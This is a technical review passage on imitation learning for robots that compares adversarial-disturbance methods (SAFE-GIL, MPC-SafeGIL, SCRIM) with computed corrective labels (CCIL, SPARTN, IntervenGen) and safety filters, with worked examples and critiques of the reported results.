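DART fits its noise to the robot's errors, and Zhang and colleagues choose a noise level in advance, but neither method accounts for obstacles. The noise pushes the expert away from an obstacle as often as towards it, so the recordings contain near-collisions only by chance. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) uses an adversarial disturbance. At every step of a demonstration, it calculates and applies the push that would move the robot most towards a collision, so the recordings show the expert steering away from collisions.

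### The game between control and disturbance

To aim the pushes, the computer needs a measure of danger. Engineers describe the failure set with a function l(x), usually the signed distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle. It is positive outside the obstacle, zero at its surface and negative inside, so the failure set contains all states with l(x) ≤ 0. The smallest value of l during a run,

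J = min over time of l(x),

measures how close the run came to failure. A run with J = 0.3 m passed 30 cm from an obstacle, and a run with J below zero collided.

Distance at one moment is a poor measure of danger, because a robot driving away from a wall is safer than one driving towards it from the same distance. Reachability analysis therefore models the problem as a two-player game. One player controls the robot with actions of size up to ū to maximize J, and the other adds a disturbance of size up to d̄ to each action to minimize it. The value V(x) is the J reached when both play optimally from state x. If V(x) is zero or less, the state is unrecoverable, because the disturbance can force a collision whatever the controller does.

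The car in SAFE-GIL's first experiment always drives at 1 m/s and can turn by up to 1 radian per second, so its tightest circle has a radius r of 1 m. Suppose it is heading straight for the middle of a round post with a radius R of 0.5 m, and the post's centre is a distance D away. If the car turns as sharply as it can, its closest approach to the surface of the post is

V = √(D² + r²) − r − R.

When D is 1.3 m, the signed distance is 0.8 m. Without disturbance, V is 0.14 m and the car just gets past. A disturbance of up to 0.5 rad/s can cancel half the turn, which doubles r to 2 m. V is then −0.11 m, so the same state is unrecoverable.

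### Calculating the push on a grid

SAFE-GIL obtains V from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. The exact version solves a partial differential equation, but the idea is easier to follow in discrete time steps, where

V(x) = min{l(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state)}.

The closest approach from x is the smaller of the current distance and the closest approach from the next state onwards. The computer stores V for a grid of states, starts with V = l everywhere, and repeats the update until the values stop changing. The adversarial disturbance at x is the push that lowers V fastest. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as the turn rate does here, this push has the full size d̄ in one direction.

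Data collection then works as follows:

1. The robot starts in a random state.
2. At each step, the computer draws a bound d̄ at random between 0 and a maximum that the engineer has chosen.
3. It looks up the push of size d̄ that lowers V fastest.
4. The robot executes the expert's action plus the push, and the computer records the clean label.

Ciftci and colleagues vary the size of the disturbance because applying it at full strength at every step could drive the robot too close to the failure set. The policy's errors are also unknown in advance, so a range of sizes is a reasonable guess.

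The method stops being practical at about five or six dimensions because its grid becomes too large. With 101 points per dimension, the car's three state components (two for position, one for heading) need about a million grid points, and the calculation took 17 seconds. Each additional component multiplies the number of points by 101, so five components need about 10 billion points and six need about a trillion, which would take up 8.5 terabytes at eight bytes per value. A coarser grid needs less memory but may miss a narrow gap. The method also needs the robot's equations of motion, which are hard to write down for a machine with legs.

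### SAFE-GIL's results and the loss of task performance

In the first test, the expert was a planning program that steered the simulated car around obstacles to a goal. The researchers trained ten policies for each setting and ran each from 100 random starts. SAFE-GIL's policies collided much less often than those trained by ordinary behaviour cloning, especially with few demonstrations. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART did not make the policies safer.

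In the second test, an aircraft in a flight simulator had to taxi along a runway, and it failed if it strayed 10 m from the centreline. The policy steered using images from a camera on the wing. The expert and the reachability calculation used the aircraft's true position, but only during data collection, so the method can train a policy that has no access to that position.

The researchers also varied the maximum disturbance, which the table gives as a share of the strongest possible steering. The car's cost combines distance to the goal, contact with obstacles and control effort. The aircraft's cost is the mean squared distance from the centreline. Both costs are averages over safe runs only.

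| Task | Maximum disturbance | Runs that failed | Cost of the safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| Car | 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| Car | 60% | 7% | 3,156 |
| Aircraft | 10% | 66% | 9.5 |
| Aircraft | 30% | 63% | 12.6 |
| Aircraft | 50% | 11% | 14.1 |

The car collided much less often, but its cost rose by 6%. The aircraft's cost rose by almost half, which corresponds to an increase in its typical distance from the centreline from 3.1 m to 3.8 m. Ciftci and colleagues explain that the disturbance fills the data with risky states and leaves fewer examples of doing the task efficiently.

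Part of the increase may come from averaging over safe runs only. With the weakest disturbance, about two thirds of the aircraft's runs left the runway, and the rest probably had the easiest starts. With the strongest disturbance, nearly all runs were safe, so the average also included difficult starts, from which even a good policy spends longer away from the centreline. Comparing the policies only on starts from which both stayed on the runway would remove this effect.

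Ciftci and colleagues recommend a disturbance of 20 to 30% as the best compromise between safety and performance. This range suits the car better than the aircraft, which still left the runway in 63% of runs with a 30% disturbance, so the right strength appears to depend on the task.

Another test with the car combined SAFE-GIL with DAgger by disturbing the expert whenever it was in control. The resulting policies were safer than those trained with DAgger alone and performed the task better than those trained with SAFE-GIL alone.

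#### A human pilot

In the third test, a person used a game controller to fly a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, past cylindrical obstacles. The quadrotor's model has six state components, so a neural network replaced the grid. The researchers trained the policies on five demonstrations on two obstacle courses, then flew each policy five times on each of these courses and on each of two new ones. Behaviour cloning hit an obstacle in 11 of 20 flights, and SAFE-GIL in none.

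This shows that a person can give useful demonstrations while a computer pushes the aircraft towards obstacles, at least in a few short flights. The paper reports no workload ratings, so it is unclear how hard this is for the person. By contrast, Oh weakened the noise in tight spaces, where people slow down. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that strong disturbances are hard to compensate for, and suggest a safety system that takes over during data collection if the expert cannot recover.

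### MPC-SafeGIL: one player and sampled runs

Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, replace the grid with simulation. Their method, MPC-SafeGIL, needs a simulator that can calculate the robot's next state, but it doesn't need access to the simulator's equations. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a computer replans at every step. Stanford University's profile page *Somil Bansal* lists a 2026 version in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, but the formulas and numbers below come from the 2025 preprint.

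Simulating a game is expensive, because every action of the controller has many possible replies. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by reducing the game to one player. Suppose one unit of control changes V by g. The controller can then raise V by at most |g|ū, and the disturbance can lower it by at most |g|d̄, so the net effect of perfect play is

|g|ū − |g|d̄ = |g|(ū − d̄).

A single player whose actions w are limited to ū − d̄ would achieve exactly the same outcome. In the example with the post, this player is a car that has no disturbance and can turn at only 0.5 rad/s. (One line of the preprint's proof apparently misprints ū − d̄ as d̄.) The proof assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly and that V changes linearly over one time step, so for most robots the result is an approximation.

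To find the disturbance for the current state, the computer

1. generates several hundred random sequences of actions, all within the limit ū − d̄;
2. simulates each sequence and notes its J, the closest approach to the failure set;
3. keeps the sequences with the largest J, typically the best ten;
4. averages them, with weights that depend on J, and takes the first action, w\*;
5. pushes the robot with the full strength d̄ in the opposite direction, so the disturbance is −d̄ if w\* is positive and +d̄ if it is negative.

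(In the preprint's formula for the weights, a minus sign gives the least safe of the selected sequences the most influence. A plus sign would fit the stated aim of maximising J.)

#### The rule on the Dubins car

The car in the example is a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that drives forwards at constant speed and can only steer. Suppose the post is slightly to the right of the car's path. The safest sequences turn left, so w\* is positive and the computer pushes the car to the right at 0.5 rad/s. If the expert steers left at 0.3 rad/s, the car turns right at 0.2 rad/s, towards the post. The recording pairs this state with the expert's left turn of 0.3 rad/s. Closer to the post, the expert has to steer left at the full 1 rad/s, so the car turns left at 0.5 rad/s. The data therefore contain a hard left turn next to a post, which an undisturbed expert would not have needed.

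Qiu and colleagues compared the sampled disturbances with those from reachability analysis in 100,000 random states of such a car. They report a mean squared error of 0.19, which they consider low. Both methods always return +0.5 or −0.5 rad/s, so the squared error is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. The sampled disturbance is therefore a fair approximation of the worst case, but it pushed in the opposite direction in about 19% of the states, unless the researchers rescaled the disturbances before computing the error.

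The sampling method also cannot detect when the direction of the disturbance makes no difference, for instance when the car is already driving away from every obstacle. All sequences then have the same J, so the sign of w\* is presumably random and MPC-SafeGIL would act like ordinary random noise.

### A quadruped among obstacles

The first full test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk 10 m past four cylinders of random size and position. The policy received 92 numbers, including distance readings from a laser scanner, and chose a forward speed and a turn rate. A separate controller moved the legs. A grid over so many dimensions would be infeasible, and SAFE-GIL would also have needed a new calculation for every arrangement of obstacles.

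For each push, the computer simulated 500 four-second sequences, or about 33 minutes of walking in total. This is feasible because a graphics processor can run many simulations at once. The expert, another planning program, modelled only the robot's position and heading, whereas the disturbance calculation simulated the whole robot.

The researchers trained ten policies per setting and ran each one 20 times on an obstacle course that was not in the training data. MPC-SafeGIL had fewer collisions and more successes than behaviour cloning, so the robot did not become safer simply by stalling more often. They also tested GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, GAIL collided about as rarely as MPC-SafeGIL but reached the goal much less often. The robot tended to circle the obstacles or miss a nearby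 goal.

Random noise did not improve safety or success on this task, and DART improved them somewhat. The effect of the adversarial disturbance depended on its strength:

| Maximum disturbance | Collision rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The difference between 30% and 50% is smaller than the spread, so nearly all of the improvement came at the highest setting, as it had with the taxiing aircraft. Qiu and colleagues write that too strong a disturbance harms the policy by pushing the robot into unrecoverable states, but the collision rate is still falling at 70%, where the table ends. SAFE-GIL makes the same claim, and its tables also end before any turning point.

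The claim is still plausible. Without a disturbance, the car driving at the post must start turning at least 0.62 m from its surface. If the disturbance can cancel 60% of the turn, the car needs 1.16 m, and at 90% it needs 2.7 m. An expert that plans its path without knowing about the disturbance will eventually start turning too late. The recordings then end in collisions or contain extreme manoeuvres that a robot should not copy. Neither paper reports how often the disturbed expert collided during data collection, which would show this problem most directly.

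### A racing car for which random noise was enough to help

In F1Tenth, a simulator of a small racing car, the policy used laser readings to control steering and speed, and the car had to complete two laps without leaving the track. The expert was a program that followed fixed waypoints on a map. With a maximum disturbance of only 20%, the policies trained with MPC-SafeGIL drove furthest and crashed least, again over ten policies per method.

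Here Gaussian and uniform noise also did better than behaviour cloning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that at racing speed even a slight push takes the car into new states. A track also has an edge on both sides, so a random push either way moves the car towards one. On a second track that was not in the training data, the best behaviour-cloning policy drove 26 m on average before crashing or finishing the lap. Uniform noise increased this to 43 m, Gaussian noise to 49 m and MPC-SafeGIL to 68 m.

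DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning because of its expert, a program that always steers towards the nearest waypoint. This works well near the intended path, but the expert's labels for the states the learner reached were too aggressive and inconsistent. The same expert gave good data under disturbance because it was in control and stayed closer to its usual path.

#### Direction or persistence?

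Qiu and colleagues attribute the advantage over random noise to the disturbance always pushing towards danger. But adversarial pushes also usually keep the same direction for many steps, whereas random pushes largely cancel out. If the expert in the Dubins example made no corrections, adversarial pushes of random size up to 0.5 rad/s would turn the car by about 29° over two seconds, or 20 steps. Uniform noise with the same limit would typically turn it by about 7°.

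The random noise may therefore have done little on the quadruped because it hardly moved the robot. Neither paper states how strong the noise was. Codevilla and colleagues greatly improved their cars' driving with unaimed steering pulses that lasted for seconds. Comparing the adversarial disturbances with equally strong, similarly long pulses in random directions would show how much the aim contributes. Without that comparison, the experiments show only that adversarial disturbances beat the kinds of random noise the researchers tried.

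### From simulated demonstrations to real flights

For the last test, Qiu and colleagues returned to the Crazyflie quadrotor, but a planning program, rather than a person, gave all the demonstrations in simulation. The trained policy then flew the real aircraft using eight distance sensors and the aircraft's estimated speed. In simulation, 41% of runs from 100 starting positions were safe with behaviour cloning, compared with 73% with MPC-SafeGIL. On a real copy of the same obstacle course, behaviour cloning succeeded in 3 of 12 flights and MPC-SafeGIL in 9 of 12.

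If the two policies were equally good, a difference this large in either direction would occur in about 4% of such tests, so the gain is probably real. The flights are weaker evidence that behaviour cloning got worse in the real world while MPC-SafeGIL did not, because a policy with a 41% success rate would succeed in three or fewer of 12 flights about one time in five.

When the quadrotor met an obstacle, the behaviour-cloning policy correctly backed away but then kept flying backwards, even after a clear opening had appeared. The undisturbed expert had rarely flown backwards, so the data contained few examples of what to do next. The disturbed expert had often had to retreat, and the policy that learned from it backed away, turned and flew through the opening. The researchers also started the behaviour-cloning policy in simulation from a state just before a real collision, and it avoided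 the obstacle. This suggests that differences between the simulated and the real aircraft contributed to the crash.

MPC-SafeGIL also avoided a walking pedestrian and flew through a densely cluttered area, where behaviour cloning failed, but the preprint doesn't give the number of flights in these tests. All of its experts were programs, so it adds no evidence to SAFE-GIL's small test of whether people can cope with such disturbances.

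### Safety filters

A safety filter monitors the robot during operation and overrides the policy when a collision is near. A reliable filter would make training for safety less important, so both papers compare the two approaches.

In the runway experiment, Ciftci and colleagues used the reachability values for the filter, which took over whenever the aircraft came close to an unrecoverable state. When given the aircraft's true position, the filter kept the aircraft on the runway. But the cloned policy had never learned to return from the edge, so the aircraft stayed away from the centreline. When the position came from a camera-based estimator trained on images from the demonstrations, the aircraft left the runway about as often as without any filter. Training the estimator on another 10,000 images from all over the runway helped only slightly, because the filter still intervened too late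 and too weakly.

On the real quadrotor, behaviour cloning with a filter had no collisions among single pairs of obstacles but collided in 40% of flights among double pairs. The filter's model assumed that the aircraft tilts as soon as it is commanded to. The real aircraft tilts after a delay, and when the same situation was simulated without that delay, the filter prevented the collision. SAFE-GIL used a similarly simplified model but had no collisions. An inaccurate model matters less during data collection, where it only makes the disturbances less well aimed, than in a filter that has to prevent a crash.

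Qiu and colleagues tested a different filter on the racing car. It simulated the next 50 steps, about half a second, and handed control to a planning program if it predicted a collision. The filter reduced collisions for both behaviour cloning and MPC-SafeGIL. But MPC-SafeGIL without the filter collided less often than behaviour cloning with it, because the filter could not prevent a collision when the car was already heading for the edge at high speed.

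Using both gave the best results. It is also sensible, since neither disturbance method guarantees that the finished policy is safe. V describes what a perfect controller could do, and the learned policy is not perfect. Collision rates of 7% for the car and 19% for the quadruped are large improvements, but few people would accept those rates in a robot working near them.

### Where small errors matter

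SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL both need someone to define the failure set in advance. That is straightforward for a robot that has to avoid obstacles, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its job, and it can fail by dropping a cube without coming near anything dangerous. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure instead how much a small error in a given state would endanger the task. They define the criticality of a state s as

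C(s) = max over δ of Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a),

where a is the expert's action, δ is an error within fixed limits, and Q is higher the more likely the run is to fail after that action. If the worst small error turns a likely success into a likely failure, the state is critical. If the robot can recover from any such error, C(s) is close to zero.

Their method, SCRIM, estimates Q by reinforcement learning. A trained policy performs the task while a second policy adds small disturbances to its actions and learns to make the first one fail. Unlike SAFE-GIL, SCRIM does this after the demonstrations and doesn't disturb the expert. It then calculates C(s) for every recorded state.

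When a robot arm stacked cubes, criticality peaked just before it gripped a cube and just before it set the cube down. Distance to the object was a poor substitute for criticality. Ordinary behaviour cloning had an average success rate of 48.5% over four simulated tasks. Giving more weight to states close to the object lowered the average to 2%, while weighting by criticality raised it to 61.5%. Success rose from 68% to 91% for stacking cubes and from 61% to 83% for hammering a nail, but it did not improve for inserting a peg, where the original policy was already accurate in the critical states.

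They also used the method on a real arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large policy that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot actions. Success rose from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging a roll of tape on a hook, with each rate measured over 25 runs. Training the disturbing policy took 50 and 150 real runs on the two tasks, in which its disturbances were meant to make the robot fail. The researchers suggest doing this training in simulation when failure is expensive.

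In one of their tests, adversarial disturbances lowered a trained cube-stacking policy's success rate by 13 percentage points when applied only in the most critical 5% of steps, and by 6 points when applied at random steps. Uniform noise in the critical steps lowered it by only 1 point, so a short random push seldom goes in a harmful direction, even in a critical state. Random noise can still do harm if it lasts long enough. In another test, noise with the same limit, applied at every step, reduced the policy's success rate from 72% to 24%.

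Ciftci and colleagues also prove that, for small errors, the expert's advantage over the policy is at most a constant multiplied by the average of

C(s) × (action error in s)²

over the expert's states, plus smaller terms. This supports giving critical states more weight in training. However, the proof assumes that Q changes smoothly with the action, which is doubtful when a robot makes contact with an object, and that the expert's action is the best one nearby. It also uses exact values of Q, and the researchers present it as motivation for SCRIM rather than as a guarantee.

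Weighting can only emphasise what the demonstrations contain. If the expert never recovered from a crooked grasp, SCRIM can identify the grasp as critical but cannot supply the recovery. Ciftci and colleagues propose using the scores to decide where to collect more data. One way would be to disturb the expert only around critical states, which would spare a human expert most of the disturbances, but they have not tested this.

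## Corrective data computed without disturbing an expert

If demonstrations contain no recoveries, a computer can sometimes calculate them afterwards. For cars, ALVINN shifted road images and ChauffeurNet fitted swerves to recorded drives, and both used simple geometry to find the corrective action. This is harder for drones, because the right correction depends on speed and tilt as well as position, and for robot arms, because they move the objects they touch.

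### CCIL: searching backwards with a learned model

CCIL (Continuity-based Corrective labels for Imitation Learning) needs only the expert's recordings. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, first train a neural network to predict how an action changes the state. If the true rule is

s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t), a(t)),

the network learns an approximation f̂ from the recorded states and actions. The computer then takes a recorded state s\* and action a\* and looks for another state s′ from which the same action would lead to s\*:

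s′ + f̂(s′, a\*) = s\*.

The pair of s′ and a\* becomes a new training example. A second version makes a small random change Δ to the action and looks for a state from which the changed action leads to the next recorded state:

s′ + f̂(s′, a\* + Δ) = s\*(next).

The policy trains on the recorded and computed examples together, by ordinary behaviour cloning.

The difficulty is that the model has no data at s′. Ke and colleagues rely on the fact that physical systems mostly respond gradually. A function is locally Lipschitz continuous if, near a given point, its output changes by at most K times the change in its input. Suppose f̂ and f have the constants K₁ and K₂ with respect to the state, and the model's error at the recorded point is at most ε. Its error at s′ is then at most

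ε + (K₁ + K₂) × ‖s′ − s\*‖.

The proof adds up three differences: how much f can change between s′ and s\*, how far f̂ is from f at s\*, and how much f̂ can change between s\* and s′.

This bound leads to two safeguards. Training penalizes model slopes above a set limit, which keeps K₁ small. The computer also rejects any label whose s′ is too far from s\*. Neither safeguard affects K₂, which is a property of the robot.

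#### A numerical example

In the linear example, the true change in the offset is f = 0.2x + u. Suppose the demonstrations now start at various offsets. The expert always applies u = −0.7x, so the offset always changes by −0.5x, and the recordings cannot show how much of this comes from the action. Two wrong models, u/1.4 and −0.5x, fit every recorded step perfectly. At x = 0.1, where the expert applied −0.07, they give different labels:

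| | Model u/1.4 | Model −0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| Slope with respect to x (K₁) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Computed offset x′ | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Where −0.07 should lead | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Where it really leads | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Error | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Error bound | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 |

A slope limit of 0.3 would exclude the second model, and a distance limit of 0.07 would reject its label. The remaining label is usable but weaker than the expert's correction, which would be −0.105 at an offset of 0.15. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not be optimal, and that keeping the robot close to a limited set of expert states could make it fail the task.

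If every demonstration stays at x = 0, CCIL cannot help. The first version finds only x′ = 0 again. The second changes the action, but the model was trained only on the action 0, so its prediction of any other action's effect is a guess. A single disturbed demonstration would supply the missing information. *Koopman-Assisted Trajectory Synthesis* (Wang et al., 2026) generates whole trajectories instead of single steps and adjusts for errors in the model. Wang et al. report particularly strong results when the expert data are narrow.

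### Simulated tasks, including those without a gain

Ke and colleagues tested CCIL on 14 simulated tasks, training ten policies per method. They first checked the labels on a pendulum, whose physics they could calculate exactly. The labels missed their targets by 0.024 on average, within the theoretical limit of 0.065. But that limit was for a displacement of only 0.005, so a label within it could still leave the pendulum further from the expert's path than before. Adding a wall that reversed the pendulum's velocity reduced CCIL's advantage over behaviour cloning but did not eliminate it.

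The next table gives scores for four walking tasks and four robot-arm tasks. "Input noise" adds noise to the recorded states but keeps the original actions.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Input noise | CCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,984 ± 673 | 1,564 ± 1,012 | 2,631 ± 304 |
| Walker | 1,923 ± 1,410 | 2,893 ± 1,077 | 3,538 ± 573 |
| Ant | 2,965 ± 203 | 3,777 ± 442 | 3,338 ± 474 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,309 ± 795 | 8,469 ± 739 | 8,757 ± 379 |
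| Pull a coffee cup | 3,553 ± 233 | 3,073 ± 786 | 4,168 ± 193 |
| Press a button | 3,693 ± 105 | 3,663 ± 63 | 3,775 ± 91 |
| Push a coffee cup | 1,288 ± 746 | 2,551 ± 858 | 2,484 ± 976 |
| Close a drawer | 3,247 ± 469 | 4,227 ± 19 | 4,145 ± 76 |

CCIL never did worse than behaviour cloning, but its gains on the HalfCheetah and button tasks are smaller than the spread. Simple input noise did slightly better than CCIL on three tasks, though the tests added noise to the sensors and motors, which may have favoured that method. MILO, another method that learns a dynamics model, scored best on closing the drawer (4,621) but did far worse than behaviour cloning on the other seven tasks. It normally needs a large extra dataset, which it did not have here.

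CCIL also did better than every other method on three drone tasks (hovering, circling and flying through a gate) and in the F1Tenth racing simulator, where it learned from just one demonstration. Ke and colleagues kept the datasets small because behaviour cloning can solve most of these tasks with enough demonstrations.

### Harmful labels on a real robot

Deshpande, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels*, tried the method on a real arm that holds a pair of chopsticks. Contact makes such tasks a difficult test, because a smooth model blurs the difference between a chopstick moving freely and one pushing against a cube. The researchers ran each policy 48 times:

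| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | CCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a 1 cm cube | 100 | 23% | 83% |
| Insert a Lego gear | 20 | 6% | 17% |
| Insert a Lego gear | 100 | 58% | 72% |
| Lift a coin lying flat | 200 | 17% | 48% |

The gains for the cube and the coin are statistically significant, but the gain for the gear with 100 demonstrations is about seven runs and could be due to chance. CCIL's advantage shrank with more demonstrations. The policies received positions from a motion-capture system, and Deshpande and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

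Their version finds the new state in a single step, s′ = s\* − f̂(s\*, a\*). If the model fits the recordings well, f̂(s\*, a\*) is the robot's recorded movement, so s′ lies as far behind s\* as the next state lies ahead of it, and the labels stay close to the demonstrated path. The model matters mainly for the filter, which rejects a label if the model's slope multiplied by the distance from s\* is too large.

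In tests of this filter on the cube task, the labels fell into two groups, those from movement through free space and those from close to the cube. Training on the free-space labels raised the success rate, while training on those near the cube lowered it. A policy trained on all the labels did only as well as behaviour cloning at best. But a very strict filter keeps only labels so close to the recordings that they may add little.

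The filter is therefore essential, but it removes many of the labels around the grasp. Ciftci and colleagues found that criticality in cube stacking peaked just before the gripper closed, so CCIL may be least useful at the stage where recovery is most important. The filter also assumes that the robot's true slope is proportional to the model's. If the model has smoothed over a contact, it could underestimate the slope there, and the filter could then keep bad labels.

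### Rendered views for a camera on the wrist

A policy that uses camera images also needs to know what the robot would have seen from the displaced position. SPARTN (Synthetic Perturbations for Augmenting Robot Trajectories via NeRF) generates these images for arms with a camera on the wrist. For each demonstration, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *NeRF in the Palm of Your Hand*, train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns a scene from photographs and renders it from new viewpoints. They then displace the gripper by ε in software, render its view, and calculate the label

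ã = ε⁻¹a,

where a is the expert's movement relative to the gripper. The new movement undoes the displacement and then does what the expert did. If the expert moved 10 mm forwards and the displacement is 3 mm to the right, the label is 10 mm forwards and 3 mm to the left.

This geometry is enough because a low-level controller moves the gripper to the commanded position. The method also assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so Zhou and colleagues apply it only to the part of each demonstration before the gripper closes.

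In simulation, they trained policies on 2,500 demonstrations and tested them on objects absent from the training data. All the policies in this table used ordinary colour images:

| Method | Household objects | Varied 3D models |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 29% | 57% |
| Rotated views only | 30% | 58% |
| DART | 51% | 58% |
| DAgger | 52% | 52% |
| SPARTN | 75% | 67% |

Rotating the camera without moving it made almost no difference, so the displaced positions seem to have been essential. SPARTN also had 100 computed copies of each augmented step, whereas DART had only what the expert could demonstrate. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of extra data that is easy to generate, but not necessarily that a computed correction is better than an expert's.

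On a real arm, Zhou and colleagues compared SPARTN only with behaviour cloning because they considered DART too difficult for human demonstrators. With 14 to 25 demonstrations for each of eight objects, the average success rate was 39% with behaviour cloning and 61% with SPARTN, over 160 runs per method. For a roll of tape, SPARTN succeeded in only one more run out of 20. SPARTN's displacements were at most 0.4 mm along each axis, compared with 3 mm in simulation, and the researchers had to tune the range separately for each setup.

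### Multiplying a person's corrections

IntervenGen starts from a few real corrections and adapts them to new situations. Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, studied robots with a wrong estimate of an object's position, often by several centimetres. The procedure runs in a simulator:

1. A person takes over in ten runs after the policy has made a mistake, and completes the task.
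2. The software moves the object and gives the robot a new wrong estimate of its position.
3. The policy runs until contact shows that it has missed.
4. The software picks one of the human corrections, shifts and rotates it to match the object's true position, and replays it.
5. If the task succeeds, the correction goes into the training data.

The method requires the objects' true positions while generating data, and it assumes rigid objects and slow movements. The robot must also be able to sense its mistake, or it can't learn when to correct it. In the main tests, the policy received the object's true position as soon as the robot touched the object.

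With 1,000 computed corrections, the policies placed a nut on a peg in 98% of runs, assembled two parts in 70% and loaded a coffee machine in 80%. With only the ten human corrections, the rates were 40%, 6% and 10%. Replaying the ten recorded mistakes instead of letting the policy make new ones gave rates of 86%, 52% and 42%, so varied mistakes mattered as well as varied object positions. Each rate comes from 50 runs of the best version saved during training, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are. On a real arm, a policy trained in simulation to grasp a block succeeded in nine of ten attempts, compared with one of ten for the policy trained on ten human corrections.

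Step 5 is a stronger check than CCIL's filter because the simulator runs the whole correction. But it checks only whether the task succeeded, so a correction that scrapes against something along the way could still pass.

### A velocity field around a planned path

Ma, Auddy and Toussaint, in *Velocity Field Based Data Augmentation for Corrective Imitation Learning*, describe a simpler way to compute a return. A planning program generates the demonstrations in simulation. For a gripper at a position x off the path, the corrective velocity is

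−α∇d(x) + v(t),

where d(x) is the distance to the path and v(t) is the planned velocity along it. The first term pulls the gripper towards the nearest point on the path, with a strength set by α, and the second keeps it moving forwards. Li, Darwiche and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation*, use a similar combination to control the robot directly instead of generating training data.

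Ma and colleagues added 500 such returns to 200 demonstrations of lifting a cube. For comparison, they collected 700 planned demonstrations from random starting positions. They tested a simple neural network and a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. During each test, they suddenly moved the cube:

| Policy and time of the move | 200 demonstrations | With velocity field | Random starts |
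|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, step 30 | 15% | 60% | 60% |
| Simple network, step 70 | 0% | 35% | 30% |
| Diffusion policy, step 30 | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Diffusion policy, step 70 | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The extra data clearly helped, but random starts worked about as well in three cases and much better in the fourth. These results give little reason to prefer the velocity field when a planner can start from more places. The source is a short abstract that covers one simulated task and omits the number of test runs.

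### Returns that pass through obstacles

The velocity formula has no term for obstacles, although the planner that produced the original path avoids them. If the path goes around the end of a thin partition, a gripper displaced towards the partition on one side may be closest to a part of the path on the other side, and the field then points through the partition. CCIL can produce a similar error. If the expert always avoided an obstacle, the recordings contain no contact with it, so the learned model predicts that the robot can move freely there. Because the model is smooth at that point, the filter does not reject the label.

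Small displacements reduce this risk but limit how much recovery the robot can learn. In *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (2025), a person instead marks collision-free boundaries around a demonstration, and the robot can generate variations within them. *PGDG* (2026), a method for two-armed robots, checks its computed recoveries in a physics simulation. *Physical AI* similarly distinguishes methods that execute generated data to check for success from methods that rely on planning assumptions. It notes that synthetic data saves money only if its labels remain valid.

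### Computed corrections compared with an expert's

Hoque and colleagues compared computed and human corrections on the two-part assembly task. The policy succeeded in 24% of runs with 100 computed corrections, based on ten human ones, and in 46% with 100 human corrections. Each human correction was more useful, probably because 100 separate corrections are more varied than adaptations of ten. But success rose to 70% with 1,000 computed corrections and 88% with 5,000. The ten human corrections took 3.6 minutes to collect and the 100 took 29.9 minutes, so collecting 1,000 from people, which the researchers did not test, would take about five hours.

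*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* tested whether computed corrections still help when an expert is already correcting the robot. The expert was a planning program, which took over when a simulated arm stalled or came close to a collision. The computer then displaced states from these corrections and calculated smooth movements back to the expert's path. It set the size of the displacements from the policy's own errors, much as DART does, but without disturbing the expert. The table gives success rates after each round of expert corrections, for an arm with three links that moves in a plane:

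| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert corrections only | 79.9% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| With fitted displacements | 82.0% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| With large fixed displacements | 83.2% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 83.4% | 84.8% |

After two rounds, the policy trained with fitted displacements was better than the policy trained on four rounds of expert corrections alone. Large displacements helped at first but did harm in the last two rounds. One likely reason is that a better policy seldom strays that far, so it no longer needs those examples. Another possible reason is that longer returns are more likely to cut through obstacles, since the rule for calculating them, as described, includes no collision check. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations.

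*RESample* (2025) notes that more data does not necessarily include the recoveries a policy lacks. It uses the current policy to find common deviations, then selects recoverable trajectories that the existing data represent poorly.

In a photorealistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, the expert's corrections alone did not improve on the initial 58% success rate. Computed corrections raised it to 69% after one round and 63% after two, with an uncertainty of four to five percentage points. The policy used images, but the software paired each displaced arm position with the original image, a mismatch that SPARTN's rendering is designed to avoid.

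### Safety during data collection and afterwards

CCIL and SPARTN make data collection safer because the expert can demonstrate normally and no robot has to approach an obstacle. IntervenGen and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* let a policy make mistakes, but their experiments did so in simulation. In the real world, someone would have to stop the robot in time.

There is much less evidence that the finished policies are safer. In the racing simulator, CCIL crashed less often than the other methods. The drone tests could not measure crashes into the ground, because Ke and colleagues had removed the floor from the simulator. Zhou and colleagues show a run in which SPARTN steered around a bottle that the behaviour-cloning policy hit, but they don't report how often either policy collided. Most failures in the engine task were collisions, so the higher success rate probably means fewer collisions,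 though the paper doesn't count them separately.

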